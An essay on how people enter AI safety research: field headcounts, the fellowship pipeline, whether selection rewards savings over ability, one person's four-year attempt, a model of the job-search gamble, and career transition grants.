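# Ability, Money and Place: Who Gets to Become an AI Safety Researcher

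## How people enter alignment research, and what selecting for ability would mean

Alignment research is the attempt to make AI systems do what people want, and keep doing it as they become more capable. It is part of the wider field of AI safety, which also covers protection against misuse and non-technical work on policy, governance and advocacy. Most of the technical work is experimental. Researchers test language models for bad behaviour or look inside them for its causes. A smaller group works on mathematical theory. *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers*, a guide from May 2026, puts the experimental share of full-time researchers above 80%.

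### The size of the field

McAleese (2025), in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, estimated that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and 500 on non-technical AI safety, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. McAleese used Google and an AI research tool to find organisations, then visited their websites and estimated each one's full-time staff. The estimates err in both directions. A member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which McAleese had put at 10 people, replied that 18 was closer. A member of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which was put at 25, thought perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant.

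A list of organisations also leaves out academics who do safety work under another name and most independent researchers, who work without an employer or university, on savings or personal grants. Missing the independent researchers is a problem when the question is about savings.

There is no comparable count for 2026, only looser estimates. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* calls 1,100 a likely undercount and puts the number of people focused on the most important risks at a few thousand, which is still tiny next to most professions. The numbers are smaller still inside the AI companies, whose safety staff might fit on one transatlantic flight, according to Olson (2026) in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*.

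Training programmes have become large relative to the field. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* cites an estimate by two training organisations, Kairos and Constellation, that around 2,000 people will go through AI safety research fellowships in 2026. McAleese's fitted growth rate for technical staff is 21% a year. Even if the technical workforce were three times McAleese's count, growth at that rate would add fewer than 400 posts in a year. The comparison is loose because some people do more than one fellowship, but not everyone will get a post.

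### The usual routes in

The usual path into the field, often called the career pipeline, begins with a short free course. The best-known provider, BlueDot Impact, has reached more than 7,000 people, and 80,000 Hours reports that nearly 1,000 of them now have full-time AI safety roles. If that is right, the estimate of 1,100 people for the whole field looks low. The next step is technical practice, for example at ARENA, a four-to-five-week bootcamp in London that covers travel and lodging for those it admits and publishes its materials for everyone else.

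After that, people try to produce a piece of research. Part-time, unpaid, online programs pair them with a mentor for about three months. The largest, SPAR, accepts roughly 20% of those who apply to several of its projects. The *Roadmap* predicts that most people will need several such programs in a row, though they can keep a job while doing them.

People have a realistic chance of getting into the full-time, paid, in-person fellowships only after that. MATS is the most prominent of these. The *Roadmap* estimates that they accept 3–10% of applicants, and the AI company Anthropic took 32 people into its fellowship from more than 2,000 applications. A fellowship that goes well can lead to a job. Career transition grants, which cover living costs while someone changes field, can replace savings at any point in the process. The whole move takes several months if it goes well, and the median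 is a year or more.

The main alternative is a PhD, which is slow but usually comes with a stipend and a supervisor. Roughly 125 of the technical researchers on McAleese's list, about a fifth, are in university research groups. In an older survey of people connected to an introductory safety course, summarised in *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights*, many respondents planned to begin or finish a PhD or other degree.

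In the main sequence, pay comes late and is tied to a place. Larkin's (2026) *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map*, updated in November, lists LASR Labs as paying £15,000 for 13 weeks in London and the Astra Fellowship as paying $8,400 a month for five months in Berkeley. Larkin notes that most of the listed programs require neither a PhD nor earlier publications. The *Roadmap*, relying on anecdote, says the median person accepted by the paid fellowships already has a first-author paper at a leading machine learning conference, or something equivalent. A program that doesn't require a paper can still fill up with people who have one, and most of them will have written it without fellowship pay.

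### Two claims about runway

Runway is how long a person can live on savings, family support or a grant, without pay from the work. Research ability is how well a person would do research if given time, guidance and resources. Selectors can't observe ability directly, so they estimate it from tests, references and finished work. The complaint that the pipeline selects for runway rather than ability usually combines two claims.

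One concern is that the field loses able people who can't afford to support themselves while they try to enter it. *Stop Applying And Get To Work*, written after seven months of applying for jobs and fellowships, advises people in the same position to start doing useful work unpaid, provided they have "a sufficient financial safety net". One reader suggested having savings for at least six months more than you plan to use, and preferably a year. The same reader later recommended having three years of savings before quitting a job, two for the work and one for finding income again. Another reader pointed out that people with children or heavy student loans cannot do this at all, and had seen some of them pressed to quit anyway.

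The other claim is that runway makes up for a lack of ability, so weaker people who have it get in. Selectors like finished work, which takes time and therefore money to produce. One commenter on the essay, who had once handed an organisation over to a capable volunteer, would much rather take on someone who had spent a few months trying to build useful things than someone who had spent them on applications. That preference seems sensible, but it also favours people who could afford to spend months that way.

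Both claims appear in a dispute in the comments on the *Roadmap*. A reader objected to the listing of Algoverse, a company that charges tuition (about $3,000, by the reader's account) for a program in which students write papers for conference workshops. The reader thought this looked like selling research credentials. The founder replied that Algoverse's safety fellowship is free, that tuition in the other program pays for mentoring and computing, and that the conferences set the standard for acceptance. The founder added that scarce research places at Berkeley had gone disproportionately to students from privileged backgrounds. The reader's worry that money can substitute for ability is compatible with the founder's point that less privileged students are shut out.

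Exclusion and substitution can each happen without the other. A fellowship would have only exclusion if it used a perfect entrance exam that nobody could pass without six months of full-time study. Everyone admitted would be able, but many able people would never sit the exam. A program would have only substitution if it had room for everyone above its bar, and an able person could reach the bar by studying on evenings and weekends, while a much weaker person could reach it with two years of savings and a fourth attempt. The program would lose nobody able, but it would admit some people it would reject if it could measure ability directly.

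Exclusion and substitution need different remedies. Money or cheaper entry helps against exclusion, but it may do nothing about substitution, or even worsen it by giving more people time to polish their applications. The remedy for substitution is better assessment, such as asking how long a piece of work took.

Savings might also correlate with ability. An engineer with two years of savings often has them because a demanding employer paid well for good work. To that extent, a savings requirement would raise the average ability of entrants while still shutting out able students and parents.

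### A worked example

As an invented example, suppose 1,000 people of equal research ability want to enter alignment research. Of them, 40% can go six months without pay, and 50% can move to the city where a fellowship meets. If the two are independent, 200 people (1,000 × 0.4 × 0.5) can do both, and the other 800 are excluded before anyone assesses their research.

Being able to go unpaid and being able to move are probably related, since the savings that cover unpaid months also cover a deposit on a flat. Suppose half of the 1,000 come from well-off families, and that 70% of this half can go unpaid and 80% can move. In the other half the figures are 10% and 20%, so the overall shares are still 40% and 50%. Then 280 people from the well-off half meet both requirements (500 × 0.7 × 0.8), and 10 from the other half (500 × 0.1 × 0.2). The total rises from 200 to 290, and nearly all of them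 are from well-off families. The relation could also lower the total. If people can go unpaid mainly because they live with their parents, then those who can go unpaid are mostly people who cannot move, and fewer than 200 remain.

Correlation also changes what happens when somebody removes one requirement and leaves the other:

| Invented case | Both requirements | Six months paid | No move needed |
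|---|---|---|---|
| Money and moving unrelated | 200 | 500 | 400 |
| Both depend on family wealth | 290 (10 from the poorer half) | 500 (100) | 400 (50) |
| Everyone who can go unpaid can also move | 400 | 500 | 400 |

In the bottom row, dropping the requirement to move adds nobody, because everyone it would have helped still cannot go six months without pay. Once the six months are paid, the requirement to move keeps out the remaining 500. An organisation that dropped only that requirement might therefore wrongly conclude that place does not matter.

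Assuming equal ability hides how exclusion affects the research. Suppose instead that ability follows a bell curve, unrelated to money or location, and that there are 20 positions. A perfect selector choosing from all 1,000 people would pick a group averaging about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean. Choosing from only the 200 who met both requirements, the same selector would pick a group averaging about 1.75. With the number of positions fixed, exclusion alone somewhat lowers the average ability of those selected, even if runway never misleads the selector.

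Real selectors are far from perfect at judging ability. If their scores correlate with ability at only 0.3, the two averages shrink in proportion, to about 0.73 and 0.53, and the gap falls from about two thirds of a standard deviation to a fifth. The worse selectors are at spotting ability, the less the field loses when they see fewer people. But 80,000 Hours argues that talent is often heavy-tailed, with top performers considerably more productive than their peers. If that holds for alignment research, a bell curve understates the loss from missing top performers, and the best person among the 1,000 has only a one in five chance of passing both requirements.

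### Three tests

Selectors' accuracy matters this much, so one useful check is the prediction test, which measures how well admission scores predict later work (their predictive validity). The main obstacle is range restriction. Programs usually see the later work only of people they admitted, all of whom scored high, and a correlation within that narrow band is weaker than it would be among all applicants. A weak result is therefore hard to interpret, while a strong one would show that the scores pick up something real but give no information about able people who were never scored. The test can bear on substitution if someone also records runway. If savings inflate scores, then among people with the same score, those with more savings should do worse once everyone has the same pay and mentoring.

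One way to test how well fellowships select for ability is to follow the people they barely admitted and the people who entered the field by another route. If the barely admitted do as well as the top scorers, the ranking carries little information in that range. If rejected applicants later do equally good work, the fellowship missed capable people. Two problems complicate the comparison. Fellowships give people training and opportunities, so a former fellow's success is partly due to the program. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, an analysis of more than 600 former fellows, does not establish what share of them would have entered the field anyway. Also, the rejected applicants who can be found in the field years later are those who could afford to keep trying, so the comparison reflects financial runway as well as ability.

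The most direct test is the barrier test, which removes a requirement, by paying for the preparatory months or no longer requiring a move, and looks at who enters and how good their work is. If new kinds of people entered and did work as good as before, that would mean the barrier had kept able people out. If their work were weaker, that would suggest the barrier had been screening for something useful, whether or not anybody designed it to. If the entrants do not change, another barrier may be holding the same people back, as in the bottom row of the table. Nothing else can change at the same time, so a program that starts paying stipends in the same year as it hires better mentors has not run this test.

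### People who never apply

Self-selection, people deciding not to apply, gets in the way of all three. A program's records begin with the application. Anthropic's fellowship can count the 2,000 or so people it turned down, but not those who were put off by the full-time requirement because of their rent. A low acceptance rate also doesn't show that most able people applied. If a costly requirement deters half of the possible applicants, the acceptance rate goes up and the program looks less selective, even though the requirement has screened out more people.

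Asking people already in the field does not fill the gap. *How to become an AI safety researcher* draws on interviews with eleven researchers and warns that they are not a random sample and that survivorship matters, because all eleven got in. Asking people earlier on helps a little. In the course survey, only 2 of 61 respondents said they would seek funding. The other 59 may have had savings, preferred an ordinary job, never heard of grants, or assumed they would be refused. The result is about as consistent with money being no obstacle as with money stopping people from trying.

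Some self-selection is also sensible. A commenter on *Stop Applying And Get To Work* advised anyone with dependants, or without a safety net, to concentrate on earning money. That may well be right for them, but a reader who follows the advice does not appear in any program's data. The essay itself argues that programs should be franker about the odds, since encouraging everybody to apply wastes the time of people with almost no chance. Greater frankness might also deter able people who underrate themselves, and a program that looked only at its own applications could not tell the two groups apart. Telling them apart would require a list of able people compiled for another purpose, before any of them had decided whether to apply.

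## Entering on savings: one four-year attempt and a model of the gamble

In March 2020 Richard Möhn, a programmer in southern Japan, published *I'm leaving AI alignment*, an account of his four years trying to become an independent alignment researcher. The details are out of date, since most of today's fellowships didn't exist then, but few people have described so fully what they lived on, what they did with the time and why they stopped.

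### Möhn's four years

Möhn began in April 2016 as a research student at Kagoshima University. He ran experiments on interrupting reinforcement learners (programs that learn by trial and reward) and spent a lot of time trying to get a job or internship at an alignment organisation. In 2017 he started working part-time to support himself, and began a software project that he hoped would get him hired by one of these organisations. In 2018 he applied to Ought, a research organisation. It turned him down, but he wrote improvements to one of its programs anyway.

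Around the end of 2018 Möhn left the part-time job, because the alignment researcher Paul Christiano had agreed to fund him. The money covered nine months between January 2019 and January 2020. In that time he built a program similar to Ought's, read the field's main writings, drew up 23 possible projects, chose one, studied the basics of machine learning for the third time and ran experiments. The funding then stopped, and the Long-Term Future Fund and the EA Foundation Fund rejected his applications for more. AI Safety Camp, where teams of newcomers carry out research projects, accepted him for its 2020 session in Toronto and chose his proposal for one of the teams, but he couldn't find money to live on while it ran from March to May.

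*I'm leaving AI alignment* opens with a diagram of what independent research requires: funding, results and relationships, time, travel and location, knowledge, and study. Möhn puts funding first because it enables everything else. Funding buys time for study and research. Study gives a person the knowledge to get results, and travel is a way to meet other researchers. Results and relationships then persuade funders to pay for more time. Because the requirements form a loop, a newcomer needs money from somewhere else to start. Möhn's came from part-time wages and then from Christiano, and he doesn't mention savings. He settled on $5,000 a month, out of which he had to pay his own social insurance and build up a reserve for periods without income. At that rate, nine months cost $45,000.

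Möhn came to think that his biggest strategic mistake was trying to produce results and get hired from the beginning. His formal education had ended with a bachelor's degree in computer science in 2014. He thought that if he had spent 2016 to 2018 on the basics of machine learning, he would have got results much faster in 2019 and might have kept his funding. Nine months after publishing the account, he added that projects might have been fine if they had all been in one area, so that each built on the one before. I take both diagnoses seriously, but money limits how far anyone could act on them.

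Studying for two years before showing anyone a result requires enough money to live on for that long, and someone who needs another grant within nine months has good reason to aim for something visible sooner.

It is hard to say whether the attempt ended for lack of money or lack of ability. Möhn thought he knew more than most young alignment researchers about making good software, but less about mathematics, machine learning and how to do research, which seemed to matter more. He also lost time to what he calls "dawdling", which he got under control only at the start of 2020. Christiano was able to judge nine months of paid work, and it did not persuade him to pay for more. That is closer to a real assessment than most applicants get, but Möhn spent some of those months on material that a master's graduate would already have known. He also lived far from other researchers and, for family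 reasons, would not move.

He could have gone back to part-time work, filled the gaps and tried again. After four years of doing what he felt he should, he didn't want to, and he returned to software.

### More recent attempts

Later accounts vary widely in how long the attempt took. In one of the quickest, *How I switched careers from software engineer to AI policy*, the writer expected to need a few years to build skills and connections but had a job in AI policy three months after leaving software engineering. *15 Unconventional Ways I Used My Generalist Background* is by someone who spent ten years as a school principal in Abu Dhabi, then worked in London and as a freelance consultant, and became an adviser on AI law and policy in 2025.

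*An AI safety career switch postmortem* describes a failed attempt to move into AI policy. After about five years as a full-time developer, its author took a master's degree in Canada, with scholarships, to make the switch. The author then applied for every government job that sounded related to technology policy, and to organisations connected with a major international report on AI safety. None of these applications led to an interview. The author gave up a year after a government summer placement ended, still puzzled that officials and researchers kept telling them how qualified they sounded.

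All three were aiming at policy. On the technical side, *What I plan on doing with my life* (2026) describes leaving a software job in December 2025 after three years, attending the ARENA bootcamp in January and then spending about a month in Montreal, where temporary housing is fairly cheap. By April its author was at a writing retreat in Berkeley, planning some small experiments. They would prefer a job studying how language models work inside, but are willing to do the research alone. A commenter on *Stop Applying And Get To Work* has worked full-time without pay for five years and used up most of their savings. The essay's author kept costs down by staying at the EA Hotel, which offers free or cheap food and lodging to people working on problems such as AI safety.

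The clear successes here are in policy. This may be weak evidence about research, since people who find a research job quickly have less reason to write about the search. We can't use stories like these to estimate a success rate or to separate the effect of savings from the effect of ability.

### A model of the gamble

Dan MacKinlay has published a model that does separate them. It concerns Alice, a senior software engineer in her mid-thirties who gives about 10% of her income to charity. She has saved enough for six months without pay and is deciding whether to spend them looking for a job in AI safety. The model needs five quantities:

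- L, the number of openings she can apply for in a year
- p, the chance that any one application leads to an offer
- D, how much better the new job would be than the old one, in dollars a year, counting pay, donations and the value she puts on the work
- c, what a year of searching costs her, including lost pay
- r, her discount rate, which is high if she cares mostly about the next few years

Offers arrive at random, at an average rate of L·p a year. An offer is worth D a year from then on, which comes to D/r in today's money. A year of searching therefore brings an expected gain of L·p·D/r and costs c, so the attempt pays if

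p > c·r/(L·D)

Alice's search costs $50,000 a year. Suppose she finds 24 openings a year, uses a discount rate of one third (roughly, a three-year horizon) and values the new job at $22,000 a year more than her present one. The threshold is then about a 3.2% chance per application. At exactly that threshold, six months of searching gives her a 32% chance of an offer, so it can be rational for her to try even though she will probably fail.

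Her runway doesn't appear in the threshold. Each month of searching is the same bet as the month before, so longer savings only let her make a good bet, or a bad one, more times. Runway matters a great deal to whether she gets in, though. The chance of at least one offer within t years is 1 − exp(−L·p·t), which with 24 openings a year gives:

| Chance per application | 6 months | 12 months | 18 months |
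|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 26% | 45% | 59% |
| 5% | 45% | 70% | 83% |

An engineer with a 5% chance per application and six months of savings gets in 45% of the time. An engineer with half that chance and eighteen months of savings gets in 59% of the time. Only the product of the chance per application (p) and the time savings last (t) matters, so three times the savings more than makes up for half the success rate. If 100 engineers of each kind try, most of those who get in come from the group that employers like less, so substitution happens without any employer making a mistake.

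The engineer with long savings, at 2.5%, is below the threshold and should expect to lose about $8,400 by trying, while the engineer at 5% should expect to gain about $10,200. Yet the engineer with long savings is more likely to end up in the field.

The model's input of 24 applications a year seems about right for some people. *From Comfort Zone to Frontiers of Impact* describes an attempt at a late-career move that involved 21 job applications between late 2023 and December 2024, at about four hours each. But Möhn sometimes needed a week for an application, and at that pace 24 of them would take nearly half the year.

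The success rates are harder to defend. Chances of 2.5% to 5% are in line with the *Roadmap*'s estimate for paid fellowships, but few people could find 24 suitable fellowship rounds in a year. Jobs can be much more competitive. Prometheus, in *Prometheus's Shortform*, describes quitting a cybersecurity job in 2022 to retrain, then getting rejections that mentioned 400 to 700 applications per post. At one hire per 400 applications, an average applicant would have a 9% chance of being hired in eighteen months of searching. Strong applicants have better odds, but the average odds have probably been getting worse. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years.

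p is the chance of an offer, which isn't the same as research ability. Möhn's lack of contacts would have lowered his p, just as his gaps in machine learning did.

### Relaxing the assumptions

MacKinlay treats applications as independent and warns that this is probably optimistic. Someone who doesn't suit one job may not suit the next one either. If 2.5% is an average, and half the group have a 5% chance every time while the other half have none, eighteen months of searching succeeds for 42% of the group, down from 59%. If the group averaging 5% is split in the same way, between 10% and nothing, its success rate after six months falls from 45% to 35%. Longer savings still give the better chance of success, but by a smaller margin.

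Rejections are also evidence about a person's chances. Someone who starts out thinking they are equally likely to have a 5% chance or none should, after six months without an offer, put the probability that they have any chance at about 35%, and after eighteen months at 14%. A long runway makes it easier to continue past the point where the evidence favors stopping. Prometheus could not tell whether persisting was smart or a route to permanent unemployment. This calculation would leave anyone who didn't know their starting odds in roughly the same position.

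Applicants can, however, improve with practice, in which case savings give them time to get better as well as more attempts. A commenter on *Stop Applying And Get To Work* became a better writer through the work tests that programs set, and got useful feedback from some of them. If an applicant's chance doubles from 2.5% to 5% after the first six months, an eighteen-month search succeeds 78% of the time.

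The model also assumes no risk aversion, so a loss of $25,000 counts the same whoever bears it. Economists often measure the effect of a loss on a logarithmic scale, where it depends on the proportion of a person's wealth that is lost. On that scale, losing $25,000 hurts someone with $30,000 about twenty times as much as someone with $300,000. Wealth then affects the decision, even though the model's threshold doesn't depend on runway. People with little money should want a higher chance of success before they try, so fewer of them will try, and those who do will tend to be stronger candidates than richer applicants.

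Dependants raise the cost of searching and use up savings faster. If they raise Alice's costs by half, her threshold rises from 3.2% to 4.7%, and her six months of savings last only four. At a 5% chance per application, her overall chance of getting in falls from 45% to 33%.

MacKinlay also assumes that a person who fails goes straight back to the old job, and admits that this too is optimistic. If a failed attempt led to another six months of looking for ordinary work, that alone would cancel the expected gain of the engineer at 5%. Prometheus feared that with continued progress in AI, the old software and security jobs would never come back.

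### When failed attempts are worth having

If Alice gets the job, another applicant doesn't, so she adds only the difference between her work and theirs. Her calculation so far leaves this out, so MacKinlay also models the whole field. MacKinlay assumes that there is a fixed number of jobs each year, and that employers know exactly how valuable each applicant's work would be and hire the best. One more applicant may improve the group that gets hired, but also means one more failed attempt.

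In the model, a failed applicant's lost pay is a private loss, and the public loses only the good the person would otherwise have done. For Alice, that is $18,000 a year in donations, or $9,000 over six months.

Whether the extra applicant is worth that depends on how quickly people become rarer at higher levels of talent. If the distribution is light-tailed, very high values are extremely rare, and the best of 10,000 people is only modestly better than the best of 1,000. If it is heavy-tailed, a few people are worth many times the average, and widening the search keeps turning up better ones.

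For an invented example, take 24 jobs a year, each held for three years, and applicants whose work would be worth $100,000 a year on average. The two families of distribution that MacKinlay uses then give these approximate results:

| Distribution of talent | Yearly gain from one more applicant when there are already 1,000 | Pool size beyond which extra attempts cost more than they bring |
|---|---|---|
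| Light tail | $2,400 | 800 |
| Heavy tail (doubling a high bar leaves 25% of those above it) | $8,700 | 8,400 |
| Heavier tail (doubling a high bar leaves 35%) | $21,000 | 365,000 |

With the light tail, a pool of 1,000 applicants is already too large, but with the heavier tail, the field should encourage nearly anyone with relevant skills to try, because a handful of exceptional people contribute enough to outweigh all the failures. *An AI safety career switch postmortem* describes taking some comfort in the thought that "a lot of people need to try and fail". That is true if talent for this work is heavy-tailed, but otherwise many of the failures are wasted effort.

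Published data can't settle which it is. MacKinlay points out that this would require both success rates and the spread of quality among candidates, neither of which is available. Programs mostly publish the number of applications. Jacob, in *Lateral Workshop Applications*, reports more than 700 for the first cohort of a three-day program for experienced professionals, people much like Alice, and says the organisers turned away some top candidates for lack of room. This is evidence about people near the cut-off, where both kinds of distribution can supply plenty of good candidates. The distributions differ among the very best, who are few, and nobody observes how the rejected applicants would have done in the job. The last two rows of the table differ only in whether 25% or 35% of people clear a doubled bar, and a few dozen hires a year would hardly be enough data to distinguish those rates.

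The assumption of perfect hiring also matters here, because a heavy tail justifies a pool of 8,400 only if employers can recognise the exceptional person in it. If they can't, the extra applicants add to the cost with little benefit.

MacKinlay also argues that in heavy-tailed cases far too many people will try. In one example, the best pool size is about 11,600, but people keep entering until there are about 178,000, though I would not rely on that gap.

 

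It comes from treating the chance of getting any job in a year as the chance on each application, which makes trying seem to cost far less than it does. Over a six-month attempt, Alice gives up $25,000 while the public loses $9,000. If she counted only what she would add beyond the next-best candidate, she would be more cautious than is best for the field. The field is likely to draw too many people only if they count the full value of the job and forget that someone else would otherwise have done it, which is an easy mistake.

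MacKinlay advises people like Alice to keep donating unless they have specific evidence both that the tail is very heavy and that they are in it, and to look for that evidence in ways that require little commitment, such as applying for a few jobs before resigning. A refused career grant would also count as evidence.

Every extra applicant in the model is a new person. When someone with enough savings applies a fourth time, that person's chance of getting in rises, but the pool doesn't grow. Savings mostly fund repeat attempts like this, while the argument for a wide search supports letting more people try once.

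### Unpaid persistence as a signal

A defender of the present arrangement could reply that a year of work without pay or supervision shows more than the size of someone's savings. It also shows motivation, and perhaps ability, in a way that no application form can. *Stop Applying And Get To Work* assumes that a volunteer who does a great job is more likely to be hired or funded than someone applying from scratch. *Honest take on AI safety programs*, written by an applicant whom several programs had rejected, argues similarly that anyone with enough interest can do independent research, and that doing so helps them get into the programs.

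No published study seems to have tested this, but an invented example shows how informative the signal could be. Suppose half of a group of 1,000 people are highly motivated, and 40% of each half can afford six unpaid months. Of those who can afford it, 80% of the highly motivated and 20% of the others go ahead. That makes 200 people who persist, of whom 160 are highly motivated. A selector is right to prefer people who persisted, because 80% of them are highly motivated, compared with 50% of the original group.

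The 800 people who don't persist include 340 who are highly motivated, 300 of whom couldn't afford to continue. Persistence is good evidence of motivation, but a selector can infer little from its absence, and one who requires it loses two thirds of the highly motivated people.

It is an even weaker sign of ability. Making a sacrifice indicates ability only if the sacrifice is smaller for able people, and unpaid months may well be a larger sacrifice for them, because a good engineer gives up a higher salary. People still searching after eighteen months have also, by definition, not been hired yet.

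The individual cases don't support the claim much either. Möhn kept going for four years and concluded that he lacked the knowledge that mattered most. *My AI safety independent research engineer path so far* describes 453 hours of work on one AI Safety Camp project over 10 to 12 months. It concludes that the team should have published what it had when the camp ended, since the extra months hadn't improved the results, so good judgement in that case would have meant stopping. The software engineer who found a policy job within three months had hardly any time to show persistence.

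Selectors still ask for unpaid work. One commenter on *Stop Applying And Get To Work* was rejected by a program that teaches machine learning. In its rejection letter, the program noted that the commenter had little public code and suggested adding AI safety projects, which the commenter couldn't build without learning what the program taught.

Part-time work is a fairer version of the same signal. Another commenter thought that most people could find four to eight hours a week alongside a job, and the 453-hour project averaged about ten. Many people without savings could manage that, though a parent with a full-time job might not. A selector could ask what the applicant was living on as well as how long the project took, since six unpaid months mean more from someone who spent most of their savings than from someone whose parents paid the rent.

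A fellowship that pays everyone the same could run the prediction test on this claim if it recorded each fellow's savings and earlier unpaid months. If fellows with more unpaid months did better research than others with similar savings, persistence would be evidence about the person. If the difference disappeared once savings were taken into account, selectors who favored persistence would have been selecting for money.

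## Grants that pay people to change careers

Career transition grants can replace the savings an able person would otherwise need to live on while changing careers. How well this works depends on what the funder requires from applicants. If a CV and a plan are enough, savings stop mattering. If the funder wants several months of earlier work in the field, applicants need another way to support themselves during those months, so a lack of runway can still exclude people before they apply.

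### The Long-Term Future Fund

For years the best-known source of such grants was the Long-Term Future Fund, which collected donations and gave small sums to individuals and new projects. EA Funds, the grantmaking organisation that housed it, reports more than 820 grants since 2017, totalling just under $35 million, an average of about $43,000 each. The total includes grants for podcasts, YouTube videos and a prediction-market company, so only part of it paid for career changes.

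In their report on the fund's payouts from May 2023 to March 2024, Zhang, Parikh and colleagues describe a grant of $40,680 to Gabriel Mukobi for nine months of a master's degree in computer science at Stanford. The money let Mukobi study instead of taking part-time jobs. Mukobi finished a few months early, didn't need the whole sum, and got into four of six PhD programs. But Mukobi had already passed most of the filters, with perfect undergraduate grades from Stanford, internships in alignment research, and a role leading a student alignment group.

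The Long-Term Future Fund's acceptance rate varied widely from year to year. *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (Bergal, 2023), by the fund's departing chair, reports 34 grants from 211 applications in 2020, or 16%. The fund accepted 37.4% of applications between January 2022 and April 2023, according to its payout report (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). Over the next eleven months it accepted 159 of 825, or 19.3%.

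Much of that last drop had little to do with the applicants. Money for the field shrank at the end of 2022, around the time the crypto exchange FTX collapsed, and the fund raised its bar for grants. Based on the fund's own numerical ratings, the new bar would have ruled out 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year. In mid-2023, the fund put on hold the weakest 40% or so of the grants that cleared the bar. The bar rose again until about September 2023 and had come back down by spring 2024.

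So a borderline applicant who failed in September 2023 might well have succeeded in early 2022 or spring 2024. Rejected applicants could wait and reapply if they had savings, but otherwise they probably had to go back to an ordinary job.

The fund was also slow. Most of its managers had other jobs and gave it 3 to 10 hours a week, while applications rose from 35 a month in late 2021 to 90 a month in early 2023. The median response time was 29 days in the period when the fund accepted 37.4% of applications. Bergal gives a mean of 54 days across the fund's whole history, which suggests that some people waited far longer than the median. One applicant commented on the Long-Term Future Fund's 2023 report that they had heard nothing four months after applying, despite sending two emails. The fund apologised for missing the emails.

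### Why it closed, and what came next

The managers of the Long-Term Future Fund closed it in August 2026. In the announcement, its outgoing lead pointed out that other grantmakers now run large programs, including for career transitions, which few did in 2017. The managers also thought they had more valuable things to do than assess small applications, work that suits full-time staff.

Another reason was legal. Grants to individuals were harder to make than grants to organisations, and so were grants to companies and grants for work close to policy. These unusual grants took a disproportionate amount of time and created risk for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity responsible for the fund. Over time, which grants the lead thought worth considering came to depend on what the charity could administer.

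Legal costs of this kind also unintentionally filter applicants, because people who need small sums and have no employer are the most expensive to help per dollar given. A university that receives a grant has an accounts department and employs the researcher, but when the grant goes to an individual, the funder has to establish that the work is charitable at all. If those checks take $2,000 of staff time (an invented figure), they add 1% to the cost of a $200,000 grant and 40% to the cost of a $5,000 grant.

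The managers decided to send up to three quarters of the remaining money through Lightcone Commons, a platform where several donors share applications, and the rest to a new Transformative AI Fund. The new fund has a full-time team and about $1 million to start with, and individuals can apply at any time. But EA Funds argues that the field already has plenty of ways to develop people, including upskilling grants, and is short of new organisations, so somebody who wants six months to study may find it harder to get a grant from the new fund than from the old one. The new fund has not yet committed to a decision time, and expects to be slower in its first months.

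Lightcone Commons has much more money to give. In his announcement, *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka (2026) expected donors to give away $15–25 million in the first round, with another round every three months. Individuals are eligible, but they compete with established organisations for the same money. The donors have now settled the first round, according to Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy*.

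### Coefficient Giving and BlueDot

Coefficient Giving, previously called Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest funder of AI safety. Its *Career development and transition funding* pays for graduate study, unpaid internships, independent study and periods of career exploration, among other things. Its example applicants include a recent physics PhD who wants six months to learn machine learning, and a professor who wants a year's sabbatical. Applicants submit a proposal and a personal statement, each of at most 250 words, along with a budget, a CV and any university transcripts. Coefficient Giving accepts applicants in any country and aims to decide within six weeks. For several weeks from May 2026, it assessed applications jointly with BlueDot but made the final decisions itself.

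The program wants to fund people for whom its money would make a difference, either because they can't find enough elsewhere or because what they have found is heavily restricted. It may turn down a promising applicant who already has equivalent support. This is the closest any of these funders comes to a means test, but the published criteria are about other funding and don't mention savings or family money. An engineer with two years of savings and no other grant would seem to qualify.

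Coefficient Giving also profiles four past recipients. Alexandra Souly left a software job at Microsoft for a master's degree in machine learning, and now tests AI models for the UK government's AI Security Institute. Bryce Cai, who had co-founded a startup, estimates that the move would have taken several months longer without the grant. Cecil Abungu, who came from constitutional law, would probably have had to do other work to pay for a PhD at Cambridge. Coefficient Giving chose these successes, so they don't show how often its grants succeed. Cai and Abungu suggest that going without a grant would have delayed or distracted them, but neither says it would have made the career impossible. The people who need a grant to enter the field at all may mostly be those who didn't get one.

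BlueDot Impact, which runs the free introductory courses, became a large funder of individuals in 2026. Its *Career Transition Grants* support a full-time move into AI safety or biosecurity. Its *Rapid Grants* fund smaller pieces of work and can cover the applicant's time and living costs as well as computing, travel or a meetup.

| | Rapid grants | Career transition grants |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Up to $20,000 | $20,000 to $200,000 |
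| Awarded so far | $4.3M across 1,359 grants | $5.3M across 84 grants |
| Average grant | $3,200 | $63,000 |
| Usual time to a decision | 5 days | 2 weeks |

Media grants and seed grants for new organisations add another $2.3 million across 30 awards, by the totals in BlueDot's *Grants*.

At the $5,000 a month that Möhn settled on, the average career transition grant would last a year and the average rapid grant less than three weeks. Recipients of a career transition grant can't have a job, even a part-time one. They must send weekly progress updates and return any unspent money if they find a full-time job. BlueDot doesn't usually pay for degrees. It asks applicants what the money would change, and "I would change careers sooner" is an acceptable answer, even from someone who could make the move without a grant.

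### What applicants need before they apply

BlueDot wants to see "evidence that you are already moving", meaning recent action and not just an intention to enter the field. Research, writing, technical projects and organising all count, as do achievements in another profession. A distinguished engineer might qualify on their work record, but for most other people the evidence will be unpaid work in the field.

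The requirement is reasonable, because BlueDot is deciding whether to pay a stranger $63,000, and recent work is better evidence than plans. But it replaces a need for savings with a need for spare time. Suppose a convincing project takes 150 hours. Someone living on savings can finish it in four weeks, while someone with a job and eight free hours a week needs about 19. A working parent with two free hours a week would need nearly a year and a half.

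Requiring a finished spare-time project favours people with savings, but less than requiring them to fund six months themselves. In an invented example, 400 of 1,000 equally able people have six months of savings. A funder offers 100 grants to people who have finished a spare-time project, which 90% of those with savings and half of those without can manage, so 660 people are eligible. If the funder picks among them at random, about 55 grants go to people who could have paid their own way and 45 to people who could not.

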